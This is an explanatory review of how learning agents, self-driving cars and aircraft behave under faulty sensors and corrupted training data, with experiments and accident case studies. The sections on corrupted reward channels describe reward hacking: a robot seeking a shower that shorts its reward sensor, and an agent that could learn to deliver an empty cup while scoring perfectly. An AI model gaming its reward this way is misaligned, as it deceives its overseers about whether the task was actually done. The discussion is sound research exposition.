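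Most of the error growth came early. In the object-lifting task, the growth rate over the first eight steps was high enough to double the error in that time in 69.7% of cases. The rate over 24 steps was that high in only 21.1% of cases, because the two runs usually stopped moving apart. An exponential curve fitted to the first few steps would therefore greatly overestimate the later error.

Goyal also let the policies choose a new action after every step, using correct observations. This often stopped the error from growing but rarely made it shrink. The policies had the information they needed to correct a deviation, but most had learned from demonstrations that contained few deviations.

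### From a missed detection to a stopped car

In many self-driving systems, separate programs pass results along a chain. A detector finds the objects in each camera image or lidar scan, and a tracker links the detections over time. A forecaster then predicts where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path for the car.

Even good detectors miss an object in some frames, so the tracker has to tolerate a few misses. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in a random 10% of frames, the chance that any particular nine frames were all misses would be one in a billion. But glare or an unusual paint colour can cause misses in many consecutive frames, so the real risk could be much higher.

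Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, traced a failure along the whole chain in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In their simulation, the car had to travel 60 metres and change lanes, which it normally did within 30 seconds. They then added four vehicles to the next lane. The detector remained as accurate as before but became slower, and the share of frames that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. A real-time system drops frames that arrive this late. The rest followed from the missing frames:

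1. The tracker deleted obstacles that had been absent from its input for more than a second.
2. When the detector reported such an obstacle again, the tracker listed it as a new object with no past positions.
3. Without those positions, the forecaster predicted the obstacle's path poorly.
4. The obstacle's actual position soon differed from the forecast, so the planner had to start again.
5. Planning takes a lot of computing, and doing it repeatedly left the car standing still, even when it was safe to change lanes.

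Every program in this chain was working, and no detection had to be false. But Pham and colleagues present only one scenario in detail, and their other tests show that dropped frames don't always have such effects. On recorded drives, where the system never lost more than two frames in a row, the forecast of an obstacle's final position moved by at most 0.34 metres on average. Dropped frames can thus be almost harmless while the tracker bridges the gaps, but disabling once a gap is too long for it to bridge.

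A brief gap in detection can also cause a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated case in which the driving system Apollo failed to detect a pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path that didn't account for them. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it could no longer stop in time.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) made the car in front disappear from a simulated system's detections for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 18 metres in that time. Collisions occurred in 27.3% of highway runs, compared with none when detection was normal. The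 paper doesn't name its simulator, so the exact percentage is hard to check, but the delay fits the mechanism that Pham and colleagues found.

A longer memory would help the tracker bridge such gaps, but would also keep false objects on the list longer. In the same simulations, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, usually after appearing for less than 0.3 seconds. Waiting for several detections before braking would prevent some of these false alarms, but would also delay the reaction to a real car.

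Trackers can also crosswire data inside the software by swapping the identities of two cars, so that each receives the other's history. In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by removing the labels. Their forecaster receives past detections as unlabelled marks on a map and selects the ones that fit the car's present position and motion. Without any tracking, its error in predicting final positions was 11% lower than that of a standard forecaster they had retrained for this condition. Like Tang and Ha's layer, HiMAP's forecaster identifies a signal by its content rather than by a fixed label.

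### Errors that never reach the decision

Most small changes in what a car detects have no effect on what it does. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on 3,376 frames of recorded driving at low and high resolution, and passed the results to a simple braking controller. Changing the resolution altered the controller's score in only 273 frames, or 8%. The controller can only keep its speed, slow down or brake hard, so a change in detection matters only if it changes the command.

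Better detection sometimes made the decision worse. In one frame, the high-resolution version found a bus that the low-resolution version had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system estimated that it was inside, so the controller braked hard for no reason. Missing the bus had kept this position error from doing harm. Across several datasets and controllers, 34% to 62% of the resolution changes that affected the score lowered it, so a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to the safety of the car that uses it.

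Rare errors can be dangerous even if the average error is harmless. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, trained a model to imitate the mistakes of real detectors, then searched it for plausible mistakes that would do the most harm. These raised a learned planner's collision rate by up to 85%.

### A model that runs on its own predictions

If an agent with a world model treats its own predictions as observations, an error can spread even when no sensor is faulty. *LIBERO-VPro* tests this with the world-action model LingBot-VA. The model receives real camera images only at the start of a task. After that, its own predicted images replace the camera feed, so any mistake in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each of the four LIBERO suites.

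| Suite | Real images | Its own predicted images |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97 | 81 |
| Spatial | 95 | 60 |
| Object | 98 | 52 |
| Long | 98 | 22 |
| Average | 97.0 | 53.8 |

Accumulating errors would explain the large drop on long tasks. But the other three suites also differ by up to 29 percentage points, so task length is probably not the only factor. For example, predicting how an unfamiliar object will look in the gripper may be harder than predicting the movement of a familiar one.

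Predicted images still did much less harm than losing the wrist camera, which left LingBot-VA with a success rate of 1.4%. One likely reason is that its predictions at least look like its training images and agree with its recent actions. Familiar object positions may also have helped.

### What stops an error from spreading

A working sensor lets an agent detect the effects of an earlier error. Suppose the robot on a rail is 10 units from its goal but first reads the distance as 100. It moves 20% of that reading, or 20 units, and ends up 10 units past the goal. If its later readings are correct, it is within 1 unit of the goal after 11 more steps.

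Robot models also perform better under temporary faults than under lasting ones. When LIBERO-VPro briefly replaced whole images with black frames or noise, the six models it tested still completed 68% to 86% of the tasks, compared with 10% to 29% when one camera was missing throughout.

Another way to limit the damage is to cap how far one reading can move the memory. Suppose the memory in the earlier example treats any reading more than 20 away from its current value as exactly 20 away. The false spike of 100 then adds 2 instead of 10, and the error drops below 1 after seven further steps instead of 22. But the cap also delays the response to real changes. If the true value jumped by 100, the memory would need 40 steps to get within 20 of it, compared with 16 without the cap. Some agents reject readings that differ too much from their predictions, which involves the same tradeoff.

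Neither measure is enough if the agent's policy doesn't work in the state it has reached. The robot on the rail recovers because its rule works on both sides of the goal. A learned policy may never have been trained on the far side, so the robot may move wrongly there even when its images are correct. Goyal therefore recommends training policies on disturbed states together with the actions that correct them. This can teach a robot to bring a misplaced gripper back to the bowl, unless the error has already pushed the bowl out of reach.

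## What if the agent learns from corrupted signals?

A robot that learned its policy from a faulty sensor's false readings keeps following that policy after the sensor is repaired. It receives correct observations but responds to them as it learned to respond to the false ones.

### How a faulty sensor teaches the wrong action

Suppose a robot arm learns by trial and error to pick up a mug, either by the handle or by the rim. The handle works 80% of the time and the rim 60%. The arm earns a reward of 1 if a pressure sensor in the gripper reports that the mug is still there. But rim grips bend the sensor, so that after three quarters of the failed ones it reports a mug that has in fact fallen. The recorded success rate for the rim is then

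0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9

and the worse grip looks better than the handle, at 0.8.

More attempts make the wrong choice more likely. If the arm tries each grip *n* times, the rim leads by 0.1 on average, and the standard error of that lead is √[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/*n*], or 0.5/√*n*. The rim has the better record about 84% of the time after 25 tries of each grip, 98% after 100, and almost always after 400.

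Random errors that affect both grips equally are much less harmful. If the sensor misreports 20% of attempts with each grip, the recorded rates are 0.68 for the handle and 0.56 for the rim. Both rates are wrong, but the handle's is still higher, so more data makes the arm more likely to choose the handle.

After somebody repairs the bent sensor, an arm that has stopped learning will keep using the rim forever, and even one that is still learning may take a long time to change. Suppose the arm always uses the grip with the better average and has recorded 400 rim grips with an average of 0.9. It will need 200 more rim grips with a working sensor before the rim's average falls to 0.8. If it has 4,000 false records, it will need 2,000 more grips. Deleting the old records would be quicker, but somebody would have to know when the fault began.

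### Why a wrong next state does so much damage

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from stored records without acting during training. Each record (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) contains a state as the sensors reported it, the action, the reward and the next state. Many methods use these records to estimate Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. They adjust Q towards the target

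r + γV(s′)

where V(*s′*) is the current estimate of what the next state is worth, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A hopping robot might earn 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall. With γ = 0.99, staying upright is worth 100, so the correct target for a good hop is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the reward is wrongly recorded as 0, the target is 99. But if a false reading makes the robot appear to have fallen in the next state, the target is 1. An error in the current state, *s*, instead attaches the action's result to a state in which the robot didn't take that action.

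Learning methods usually minimise the squared error, which makes Q the average of its targets. If 30% of the records for this hop show a false fall, Q is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 70.3. A common remedy is the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared errors but limits the pull of large ones:

ℓ(x) = x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With δ = 1, the same records give Q = 99.6. This protection would cause an error if the robot really did fall 30% of the time, because the right answer would be 70.3 and the Huber loss would still give 99.6.

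Yang, Zhong and colleagues measured these effects on three simulated robots in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023). They added random noise to one element in 30% of the records, trained agents on the corrupted data and tested them with clean inputs. These are the scores for Hopper, a one-legged robot, averaged over four training runs, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

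| Corrupted element | Imitation | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 52.0 | 62.4 |
| Action | 22.8 | 76.3 | 90.6 |
| Reward | 19.5 | 69.7 | 84.8 |
| Next state | 19.5 | 1.3 | 51.5 |

IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates values and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than average. It still performs fairly well when the recorded rewards are false, but fails almost completely when the recorded next states are false. Yang and colleagues' version, Robust IQL, rescales the observations, uses the Huber loss and trains several estimates of Q. These estimates differ more on corrupted records, so the method can give those records less weight.

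Plain imitation lost only 0.4% of its clean score on average across the three robots, partly because it never uses rewards or next states. But it scored only 23.7 on average, compared with 60.0 for Robust IQL. It did poorly even with clean data, so its small loss from corruption is little reason to use it.

### Deleting or repairing the records

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting exactly the corrupted records didn't fully restore performance, especially when the dataset was small. Deletion leaves gaps in the sequence of events, which particularly hurt methods that learn from whole sequences.

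ADG repairs the records instead, using diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise. One model estimates how much noise each record contains from the record itself and those before and after it. A second model learns from the records that seem clean and corrects the others. Methods that learn from single records did about as well with the repaired data as with perfect deletion, and sequence methods did much better. But ADG needs some clean records to learn from, and there would be none if, for example, a joint sensor had read five degrees too high from the first day.

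Theoretical work often assumes a similar limit. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a standard model in which an attacker can change any records it chooses, but fewer than half of them, whereas a miswired sensor can easily corrupt half or more.

### A sharpness-aware optimiser

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, change how the network learns without altering the data. They suspect that corrupted data leads training to fragile solutions, where a slight change in the network's parameters would greatly increase its error. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours flatter solutions, where the same change would increase the error less. Before each update, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the error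 fastest, calculates a correction there, and applies it to the original parameters.

Xu and Chen corrupted 30% of the data for the same three robots, either at random or with errors chosen to mislead a trained value estimate. They corrupted the observations alone or a mixture of observations, actions and rewards. Each figure below is an average over six conditions with three training runs each.

| Method | Random corruption | Random, with SAM | Adversarial corruption | Adversarial, with SAM |
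|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

SAM improved IQL in all twelve conditions, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Nearly half of IQL's average gain under adversarial corruption comes from one condition, where Hopper's score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 27.9 across three runs. Robust IQL got worse with SAM in four of its twelve conditions. Xu and Chen also chose SAM's step length separately for each robot and kind of attack, while the original methods kept their usual settings.

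Scores for the same method also vary a lot between papers. With random noise in Hopper's observations, Robust IQL scored 62.4 in Yang and colleagues' tests but 44.1 in Xu and Chen's. That 18.3-point gap is about twice the 9.1 points that SAM added there. Which method works better can also depend on the amount of corruption. In *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), an older method did better on a maze task when the data contained fewer random actions, but the paper's new method did better when they made up 40%.

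An agent trained on corrupted data can score well in tests but still explore poorly. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, studied agents that learn from stored data and then continue learning by acting. Corruption left their policies with a small probability of choosing each of many poor actions. This hardly affects a test that always uses the most probable action, but it wastes time when the agent samples actions to explore. On Hopper, the problem was worse with Robust IQL than with ordinary IQL. Making poor, rarely chosen actions even less likely improved results by about 13.6%. The data collected while acting was also corrupted, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a policy would recover with a repaired sensor.

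### When the reward itself is a faulty reading

The reward also reaches the agent through some kind of sensor or program, as in the mug example. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their model, each state *s* has a true reward Ṙ(*s*) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

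R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In the shower, C_s turns every reward into 1. Elsewhere it may leave the reward unchanged.

Reward errors tied to particular states are far more dangerous than random noise, because an agent that maximises observed reward will seek out the states where the error raises its reward. If one state in a thousand has an inflated reward, an agent that moves at random will rarely visit it, but a capable learner may spend nearly all its time there.

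Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can solve this problem without some assumption about the corruption. They measure failure by regret, the amount by which an agent's true reward falls short of the best possible. The proof compares two worlds:

1. Take any world, and construct a mirror world in which a state worth *x* is worth 1 − *x*. Choose the corruption there so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards as before.
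2. The agent has the same experience in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way. If it earns G in the first world over *t* steps, it earns *t* − G in the mirror world.
3. Let M and *m* be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the first world. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror world is then *t* − *m*.
4. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − G) = G − *m* in the mirror world. These add up to M − *m*, so at least one of them is half of M − *m* or more.

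*M* − *m* is the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world. If we take the first world to be the one where this regret is largest, the argument shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum regret. For example, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes does well if the shower reading is false, but badly if the cake reading is false.

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even if it treats the reward it observes as evidence about the true reward, instead of as the thing to maximise. This can happen even when only two states are corrupt and most states are fairly good, because the agent has no way to learn which two are corrupt.

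### Checking a reward from somewhere else

The robot can measure the shower's value only while standing in it, where the sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider feedback that lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent's readings are corrupt in at most one of them. In both rooms it receives the same report, that the first room is worth 0 and the second 1. The report must be true, because if it were false, the readings would be corrupt in both rooms. If the agent could only measure the room it was in, it would still get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, but the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

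If readings are corrupt in at most *q* states, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, reports from five states are enough, since at least three must be right. But this works only if the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. A supervisor who is mistaken about the shower will give the same wrong answer in every room. The proof also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Swapped or frozen inputs could prevent that, a case Everitt and colleagues left open.

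Without extra feedback, an agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with one corrupt square, which appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good squares worth 0.9. With four good squares, a standard learner observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.01. The randomising agent observed about the same reward, and its true average was 0.77 with a threshold of 0.8. Randomising is a poor defence when good options are rare. With one good square, the agent's true average was only 0.05, far below the 0.45 that an even choice between the two squares would give.

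### Estimating how far to trust feedback

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, designed an agent that estimates the reliability of its feedback from its own learning. It tracks how much its policy changes, whether it keeps preferring the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. Experiences that coincide with stable learning get a weight *w* near 1, and others get a lower weight. The agent multiplies each policy update by *w*.

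They tested this on a simulated running robot, with five training runs per method. When random values replaced 30% of the rewards, the average score rose from 804.6 to 854.4. That gain is well within the variation between runs, although the worst run improved from 383.1 to 633.5. When the replacements occurred only in certain states, the average rose much more, from 1,054.0 to 1,914.3. But the false rewards were still random, so unlike the shower, they didn't consistently reward the robot for going to those states.

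Stable learning is also a doubtful sign that the reward signal is accurate, since a shower that gives full reward every time would probably produce a very stable policy. The mirror-world argument applies to any measure of trust that an agent calculates from its own experience, because that experience is the same in both worlds. In another test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward early in training, and the agent's trust fell. But it would have fallen just as far if the reversed rewards had been the true ones. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the method can resist deliberate deception.

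Zhang and colleagues also trained an image classifier with some wrong labels for the first 30% of its training and correct labels afterward. Its accuracy recovered to about 98%, which suggests that enough correct data can undo the practical effects of a temporary fault. They interpret the classifier's continued high confidence after the correction as lasting damage, but accurate classifiers are normally confident, so the recovery in accuracy is the clearer result.

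Knowing how often a sensor is wrong makes the problem much easier. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Two of the 108 squares on its map have coffee machines, and its coffee detector is right 99% of the time. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the map, the detector would correctly report coffee 198 times and falsely report it 106 times. So when the detector reports coffee, there is only a 65% chance that the agent has found any.

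The Prob-IRM method learns the stages of a task, such as "no coffee yet" and "carrying coffee", along with the events that lead from one to the next. It keeps a probability for each stage instead of treating every detection as true. If these probabilities often disagree with how episodes end, it learns a new set of stages. In most tests it eventually did about as well as an agent that received the correct stages from the start, even when 20% of the detections from one sensor were false. An earlier method that took every detection as true did well on the map tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

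When 20% of detections were false, Prob-IRM learned to visit three places in order, but it did less well with four and mostly failed with five, because it rarely saw a successful attempt without a false reading.

Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent always finds out correctly whether it succeeded, which provides the kind of safe observation that Everitt and colleagues' result requires. If the faulty coffee detector were also used to judge whether the delivery had succeeded, the agent could learn to bring an empty cup to the office and still record a perfect score.

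## What has happened when aircraft and cars acted on bad sensor data?

The best-documented accidents involving bad sensor data come from aviation, where investigators can read the flight recorder and rerun the flight software. Engineers wrote that software by hand rather than training it on data, so investigators can often trace a failure to one particular rule. Cars that drive with trained networks have also crashed when glare, fog or dust impaired their cameras, but much less is public about what happened inside the networks.

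### An altitude labelled as an angle

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when the nose of the Airbus A330 suddenly dropped. The air was calm, and neither the pilots nor the autopilot had commanded a dive. The drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

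The A330 has three identical units that supply its computers with airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began sending short spikes of false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), concludes that the unit was probably combining the value of one quantity with the label of another. This kind of error is a form of crosswiring that occurs inside a processor.

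Each reading leaves the unit as a string of 32 bits. Eight of them give the label and up to 19 give the value. What a value bit is worth depends on the label:

| Bit | Worth in an altitude reading | Worth in an angle-of-attack reading | Setting at 37,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 32,768 feet | 45° | 1 |
| 26 | 16,384 feet | 22.5° | 0 |
| 25 | 8,192 feet | 11.25° | 0 |
| 24 | 4,096 feet | 5.625° | 1 |
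| 23 to 20 | 2,048 to 256 feet | 2.8° to 0.35° | 0 |

With an angle-of-attack label, the bits for 37,000 feet therefore read 45 + 5.625 = 50.625 degrees. The first false angle on the flight recorder is exactly 50.625 degrees. (The remaining 136 feet fall in bits too small for the recorder's version of the angle.)

The match is even clearer for the Mach number, the plane's speed relative to that of sound. In 88% of the false Mach readings, the bits were the same as those for the altitude at that moment, even as the plane descended. The angles matched less consistently. The first spike of 16.875 degrees matched the altitude of 12,492 feet, but later spikes of the same size didn't match the altitude. The unit may have been repeating a stored value or using data that the recorder didn't keep.

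The unit's own checks missed all this, apparently because the readings were mislabelled after the first check and before the second. The first check tested whether each value was within a permitted range, which for Mach was 0 to 1. The unit sent two false Mach readings of 1.016 as valid, so the mix-up must have come after this test. The unit then added a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect a bit that has changed in transit. It calculated this from the mislabelled reading, so the parity was correct.

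The ATSB never found what triggered the fault. After testing, it considered a software bug or radio interference unlikely. It suspected a rare trigger, possibly a high-energy particle hitting a chip, combined with a slight weakness in the hardware.

### How the spikes passed the flight computers

The flight computers received the angle of attack from all three units, and units 2 and 3 were working normally. For most quantities, the computers used the middle one of the three values, which a single faulty unit can't push very far. But sensors 2 and 3 for the angle of attack sit close together on the right of the fuselage, and both can mislead when the plane slips sideways. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these rules to protect it:

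1. If any of the three values differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3. They also suspended, for that one sample, their usual limit on how fast the average could change.

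Two short spikes could get through if the second was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Airbus reproduced the dive in a simulation with these values:

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Second spike, 1.2 seconds after the first began | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |

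The middle of the three values would have stayed near 2.3 degrees throughout.

At 26 degrees, the computers responded as if the wing were about to stall. One safeguard moved the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) 4 degrees nose-down, and another added 6 degrees. After the spike ended, the limit on rapid changes slowed the return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the control stick had no effect. The plane pitched 8.4 degrees nose down and lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

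A worse sensor fault would have done less harm. If the reading had stuck at 50.6 degrees, the first rule would have rejected the unit after one second. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a mode without the first safeguard. The A330 would have passed a test with one spike or a constant error.

The same unit had sent similar spikes for half an hour on a flight in September 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. When another Qantas A330 developed the fault in December 2008, its crew had a new procedure from Airbus and switched off the faulty air data after 28 seconds. Airbus later redesigned the rules for handling angle-of-attack data. It had introduced the gap in the old rules in the early 1990s while fixing a different problem found in flight tests, and its reviews and simulations never covered two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

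### A rocket and two airliners

On 2 July 2013, a Proton-M rocket carrying three Russian navigation satellites crashed about 32 seconds after lift-off. A government commission found that the manufacturer had wrongly installed three sensors that measure how fast the rocket turns left or right (yaw), according to Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013). The wreckage showed signs of forced assembly, which SpaceNews reported were consistent with sensors turned 180 degrees from their correct position. A yaw sensor mounted that way registers a left turn as a right turn, so the controller's corrections can add to the error, as with the inverted pendulum. The commission's chairman told Itar-Tass that the rocket exceeded its yaw limits in the thirteenth second. Comparing the three sensors would not have revealed the fault, because all three were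 wrong in the same way. The missing check was to turn the rocket or the sensor on the ground and see whether the reading had the right sign. Russia's deputy prime minister disputed the finding because the sensors had colour codes and different lengths to prevent such a mistake, according to Advanced Television's *Russia denies rocket crash cause* (2013), but the signs of forced assembly suggest that the sensors could have been pushed into the wrong position anyway.

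The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them during any flight. In the first accident, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. In the second, its reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had corrected it. It did not compare the reading with the other sensor's. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but a disagreement of 21 degrees is reason enough not to move the controls. Boeing's revised MCAS does not act if the sensors disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. The A330 would have rejected lasting errors like these within about a second.

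### Cars that may not notice when they can't see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses trained networks to steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a program to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the camera images and to warn the driver. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether that program works.

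NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which killed one person and injured another. The agency alleges that FSD failed to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records also include further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

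In these cases the cameras may have been working properly, with light or dust in front of them causing the false or missing information. Benchmarks of corrupted driving sensors reproduce this kind of corruption, but they don't include the driver, who is the last safeguard here. A driver warned one second before a collision at motorway speed can do very little.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 it said that it had eliminated the glare problem with "direct photon-counting", a different way of using the camera's signal. Almost a year later, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had it.

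The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and NHTSA (2026) estimates that this covers 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from July, gives a good idea of what remains unsettled. It asks Tesla

- how many examples of fog, glare and dust the detection program had in its training data, and how often it misses them or raises a false alarm
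- why an update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of using only cameras
- whether public claims such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" are accurate.

The title of that document is suggestive, but its contents aren't public, and we can't tell from nine crashes of cars without working radar how many of them radar would have prevented. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no published reply or recall, and the investigation appears to be still open, so the defect is still only alleged.

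### From accidents to accident rates

An accident report explains how a failure happened, but usually gives little indication of how often to expect another. The A330 is a partial exception because its flying hours are known. The ATSB counted one such dive in more than 28 million hours, or fewer than 3.6 per 100 million hours. This is below the European limit of 10 per 100 million hours for failures of that severity. But with only one event, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 20 per 100 million hours, so the true rate could be twice the limit.

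Even the number of miles FSD has driven in poor visibility is unavailable. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, and for the expected and actual effect of each update on crash rates. But total mileage would not be enough to calculate the crash rate in poor visibility. If the nine crashes had happened over 5 billion miles, for example, the overall rate would be one per 556 million miles. If only 1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, the rate in those conditions would be one per 5.6 million miles.

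The investigation's death count also can't be fairly compared with the national death rate, because it covers only crashes in poor visibility with FSD switched on, while the national rate covers every kind of crash. NHTSA's estimate for all driving in the United States in 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. One death in the same imaginary 5 billion miles is 0.02 per 100 million, which would make FSD look sixty times safer. A fair comparison would need the crash rate of human drivers in similarly poor visibility.

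The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can't easily correct the count because the federal crash records are partly redacted, a problem Hill and Parkinson (2026) also raise in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Even in aviation, a sensor fault that does no harm can attract little attention. A routine test of the A330's system after the 2006 spikes found nothing wrong, and the same unit was flying two years later.

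The aviation figures can't substitute for the missing figures on cars. The A330's flight hours all tested essentially the same 1.2-second rule, but Tesla's networks change with each update, and a new version can handle fog better and glare worse. The July letter therefore asks Tesla to compare versions and to define "regressions", a measure that appears often in Tesla's internal documents. Without such comparisons, a crash rate averaged over several years of FSD would combine different versions, most of which Tesla has already replaced.

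## Can training make an agent tolerate bad inputs?

A robot that learned only from demonstrations with working cameras has never had to act without one. To prepare it for bad inputs, developers can corrupt some of the training data or train the policy against a program that searches for the most harmful errors. Neither method can supply information that the remaining sensors lack, so at best the policy learns to make good use of what is left.

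### Training on corrupted examples

The simplest method is to add corrupted copies of demonstrations to the training data. A program corrupts a recorded image, for example by blurring it, and pairs it with the action that the expert took. Blurring the image doesn't change where the bowl is, so the right action stays the same, and the network learns to give it for both images.

For a moved camera, the extra image must show the scene from another viewpoint, which a simulator can provide. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reset a simulator to moments from 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations. They rendered each moment from the usual camera position and from a changed one, which gave 338,575 pairs of images with the same correct action. They fine-tuned π0.5 on these pairs and tested it on the camera tasks of LIBERO-Plus.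 They hid the wrist camera throughout because the policy could have relied on its unchanged view, so the scores are not comparable with those of π0.5 using both cameras.

| Training | Success with the usual camera | Success with a moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Public data with moved cameras, unpaired | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Paired views | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views and a consistency objective | 94.2% | 87.2% |
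| The same objective with mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Training on the unpaired data lowered performance with the usual camera by 12.4 percentage points, while training on the paired views did not lower it. The two datasets differ in other ways, so pairing may not be the only reason.

The consistency objective works on the way π0.5 produces actions. The model starts with random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a sensible movement, and the network outputs the direction of each step. Let *u* be the correct direction, and v₀ and vₚ the network's outputs for the usual and the changed view. The training loss is

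½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖vₚ − u‖²) + λ‖vₚ − v₀‖²

With *m* for the average of the two outputs and *d* for half their difference, this equals

‖m − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖d‖²

Training on pairs therefore penalises disagreement even when λ is zero, and the new term only raises the penalty. In one dimension, if the correct value is 10 and the outputs are 9 and 13, then their mean *m* is 11, half their difference *d* is 2, and the ordinary loss is (11 − 10)² + 2² = 5. Huang and colleagues' software averages the two terms differently and gave ‖d‖² a weight of about 2.8, so the loss would be about 12.

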